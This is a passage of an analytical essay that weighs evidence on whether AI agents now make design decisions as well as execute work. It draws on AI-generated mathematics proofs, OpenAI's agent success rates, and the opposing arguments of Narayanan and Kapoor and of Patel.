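Part of that idea needs only school algebra. If *y* = 2*x* for an element *x*, then 2*y* = 4*x*, so requiring that 2*y* = −*x* is the same as requiring that 5*x* = 0. Cogentic had replaced one complicated condition with two simpler, linked ones that resemble the case of 3, which mathematicians already knew how to handle. The remaining counting was still hard, and Cogentic used methods from ergodic theory, a distant branch of mathematics, to show that the errors cancel out.

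Pagano then turned the idea into a method for every odd prime and gave it back to the agents. They used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and to show that a fixed share of quadratic fields have class groups whose size is divisible by three. A second system, Aletheia 2, used the method to improve a bound for 7. Aletheia 2 had also helped people understand and generalise Cogentic's proof.

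Neither outlet reports who chose the problem. Who chose it hardly matters here, because Cohen and Lenstra had posed it 42 years earlier and its importance was well known in the field.

Cogentic also did much of what a person in the architect role does. A coordinating agent splits each problem into several directions, and other agents explore them in parallel. Some reviewing agents criticise each draft, while others compare drafts to look for shared mistakes. When they reject a draft, the system keeps any intermediate result that passes a further check. The designers don't allow the coordinator to guess the answer or favour a mathematical route, perhaps so that one early opinion can't mislead the other agents. Finally, Cogentic translated the main theorems of both papers into Lean, which checked them.

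Other results had even less human involvement. Google published six Cogentic papers on 25 November, including a faster proven method for factoring whole numbers. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people contributed nothing beyond the initial prompt. In February, Google DeepMind (2026) had described a paper in arithmetic geometry that the first version of Aletheia generated without human intervention. Together with the Cohen–Lenstra proof, these papers are strong evidence that AI can produce something new. They are weaker evidence that experts no longer help, because companies publish their successes and we don't know how many problems the agents failed to solve.

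### Taking responsibility for ideas that came from AI

*Classification of torsion of elliptic curves over sextic fields* (2026) shows how a person can answer for mathematics they didn't invent. The paper classifies certain groups that belong to elliptic curves, a type of equation that number theorists study. The author states that GPT-6.1 Sol produced almost all the mathematics in the first version of the proof. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the proof, repeated the computations and drafted the manuscript. The author then went through the paper line by line and rewrote most of it. They claim to understand it completely and take full responsibility for it.

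The author also has AI-generated proofs for the next four cases, but plans to combine three of them with this one only after fully understanding and verifying them. The author's understanding, rather than the supply of ideas, limits the pace. Alpöge instead published a proof he hadn't mastered, which was defensible because Lean could establish that it was correct. A clinic that released a medical-records system without mastering it would be harder to defend, because the tests would cover only the situations somebody had thought of.

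### A text analysis that people kept in charge

Ververs and colleagues studied what developers mean by "collaboration" by applying open coding to 154 short survey answers. In open coding, a researcher labels the concepts in each answer and revises the labels as patterns emerge. In this study, a researcher supplied the major ideas and kept control throughout, while a coding agent added minor ideas and did the repetitive labelling. They worked in eight rounds, and a person took one to three hours to review the document from each round. The total of eight to 24 hours spent reviewing suggests that the aim was a better analysis as much as a faster one.

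This division fits the usual picture of people keeping the novel part, but the researchers chose it in advance. They cite earlier work by Gomes and colleagues in which language models helped little in defining labels from scratch. They also cite Baltes and colleagues, who had Claude Code both develop the labels and apply them to complaints about low-quality AI output. Nobody compared the two approaches on the same answers, so the Ververs study can't show that the agent would have failed if the researchers had let it supply the main ideas.

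Such a comparison would be difficult because no tool can check an interpretation the way Lean checks a proof. Two sensible researchers can sort the same answers into different categories, and the better set is the one that helps answer their question. A person therefore keeps control partly by knowing what they want to find out.

| | Riemann hypothesis | Cohen–Lenstra | Text analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
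| Who chose the problem? | Alpöge | Not stated, but people posed it in 1984 | The researchers |
| Who supplied the main ideas? | Alpöge at first, then increasingly Claude | Cogentic; Pagano later generalised them | A researcher |
| Who checked the result? | Lean, with people checking what the theorems state | Reviewing agents, then Lean | A researcher, after every round |
| What made the result acceptable? | An exact statement that the proof had to establish | An exact statement that the proof had to establish | The researchers' judgment |

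### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's researchers give agents a mixture of work, and their results, unlike the famous proofs, include failures. In OpenAI's November 2026 report, agents' unaided success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. From August to mid-October, the report's success rates were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code to serve finished models.

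OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign, so the increase doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. The agents have improved more than the increase indicates if researchers now attempt harder tasks, and less if researchers have learned to avoid tasks the agents can't do.

Novelty could explain part of the gap between 79% and 25%. Monitoring a training run involves looking for familiar warning signs, while writing serving code may involve getting a new kind of model to run on particular hardware. But serving code also has more parts that must all work at once, and writing it probably requires more knowledge of the company's systems. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a five-step task 77% of the time and a 27-step task 25% of the time. The number of steps alone could produce a gap about this wide.

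The mathematics results are also evidence against novelty as the main explanation. If new ideas were the hardest part for agents, we would expect them to write serving code easily and fail at conjectures that experts had been unable to settle for decades. The comparison is rough, because Cogentic makes many attempts and reviews them before anyone sees a result, while OpenAI's figures describe ordinary requests. OpenAI could isolate the effect of novelty by comparing tasks with the same number of steps and equally good tests, where only some have a similar solution elsewhere in the company's code.

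In September, OpenAI wrote that its staff still chose what to research and which findings to follow up, and decided when to expand, halt or release a system. By mid-August, its research agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human effort, but high-level planning was a minimal part of their output, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The small share of planning doesn't mean agents had little influence on plans. A research plan may fill a page and its code thousands of lines, so even an agent that wrote every plan would produce mostly code.

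There is some direct evidence that agents struggle when a research question is open. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a test in which researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, as written down by the papers' authors, along with computing power and thousands of dollars' worth of access to AI models. The agents weren't yet able to do the research, even though people had already chosen the questions. Two papers are a small sample, but METR's staff were similarly unimpressed by the evaluations that models designed for them. In both cases, the difficulty was judging what was worth doing.

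### Decide, execute, deliver

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe software development and many other kinds of knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". People decide what to make, carry out the work, and turn the result into something others can use. They argue that AI compresses the middle layer, but that more capable models alone won't be enough to automate the outer two. At the clinic, even with a perfect programmer, the vets would still have to settle the allocation rule, and somebody would still have to move the old records, train the receptionists and deal with angry owners.

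The argument therefore doesn't depend on AI being bad at anything in particular. It is closer to the claims that people must answer for results and say what they want, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor can expect it to hold as models improve.

Their evidence comes mostly from employment. Software has capable AI, rapid adoption and few regulatory barriers, so if AI replaced workers once it reached some threshold of ability, it should have replaced software workers early. They looked at layoffs that companies or journalists had linked to AI and found other causes. Block, a payments company, had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic, and Snap was under pressure from an investor to cut costs. In a survey of over 1,000 executives, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had done so because of AI they had already introduced. New York State asks companies to declare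 whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. Of the roughly 25,000 workers in those filings, only 46 worked for a company that said it did.

This is good evidence that AI hadn't caused mass layoffs by June 2026, although companies may have had reasons not to tick the box. It is much weaker evidence about who designs the software, because a firm could keep its whole staff while agents made more and more of the design decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that AI affects jobs more through slower hiring than through dismissals. The gap Demirer and colleagues measured between commits and releases is better support for the outer layers, at least for delivering.

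### The case that agents will design too

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away.

Part of the case is that the transition has begun. Patel cites METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

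The rest of the case is about what kind of originality research needs. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but replies that AI still solved a problem with a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. In mathematics, a new theory may be worth more than the answer to an old question, but AI companies mainly want whatever makes their models better or cheaper to train, whether or not it is deep. Persistent agents that combine existing ideas from many fields could therefore be more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

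Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Its main ingredient, a mechanism called attention, already existed. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have assembled the pieces two years earlier. If so, an agent that kept trying combinations might have found one of the most important designs in the field without what we would normally call genius. The example is persuasive about the idea itself, but it is much easier to see which pieces belong together in hindsight.

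In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader who uses AI all day at work says that none of this matches what they see. Patel agrees that current models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive, and that it would be naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work. The forecast concerns AI research first, and other work only after AI has improved itself. Other experts expect this to take longer. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

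### How both arguments fare against the cases

The mathematical cases are a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor if "deciding" includes choosing how to solve a problem. Claude proposed the length of the chain of theta lifts, and Cogentic decided to split the condition in two and use ergodic theory. These were excellent design decisions. If "deciding" covers only the goal, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds in every case, but people would decide much less than an architect does now. For example, the clinic would say that urgent animals should come first and nobody should lose two appointments, and agents could choose the modules, the interfaces and the order of the work.

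AI has taken over somewhat less of the delivering. After the Riemann proof passed every check, mathematicians still couldn't explain it to each other, and the elliptic curves paper's author is holding back further results until he or she understands them. But three AI models helped write Rubinstein's guide, and Aletheia 2 helped people understand Cogentic's proof. Agents are doing some of the explaining, though people still have to understand the results themselves.

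Patel is right that novelty offers people little protection where somebody can state the goal exactly and a machine can check whether it has been met. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that the methods behind the Riemann proof will make AI good at "anything you can definitely test". OpenAI's serving code doesn't fit this view well. A company can test fairly well whether such code is fast and gives the right answers, yet agents completed only a quarter of these tasks on their own. One explanation is that the tests miss much of what matters, such as how the code fits the rest of the system. In that case, somebody will have to write down a good deal of unwritten knowledge before the rate rises quickly. The other is that agents need many more attempts than they get in daily work, in which case the rate should rise quickly as computing gets cheaper.

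AI research also has goals that nobody can test definitively. A company can measure whether a new training method lowers the cost of a model, but it can less easily measure whether the model is safe to release. OpenAI says it leaves that decision, among others, to people.

Most of the clinic's core is of this less testable kind. An agent might well invent a better way to share out scarce appointments than the developer and the vets could. The developer could ask for five different rules, apply each to last month's requests, and show the vets which animals would have waited and for how long. The vets wouldn't need to think of the rules themselves, but they would have to decide from the results which ones they could defend to an owner. They might reject all five if they found a diabetic cat booked for three in the afternoon.
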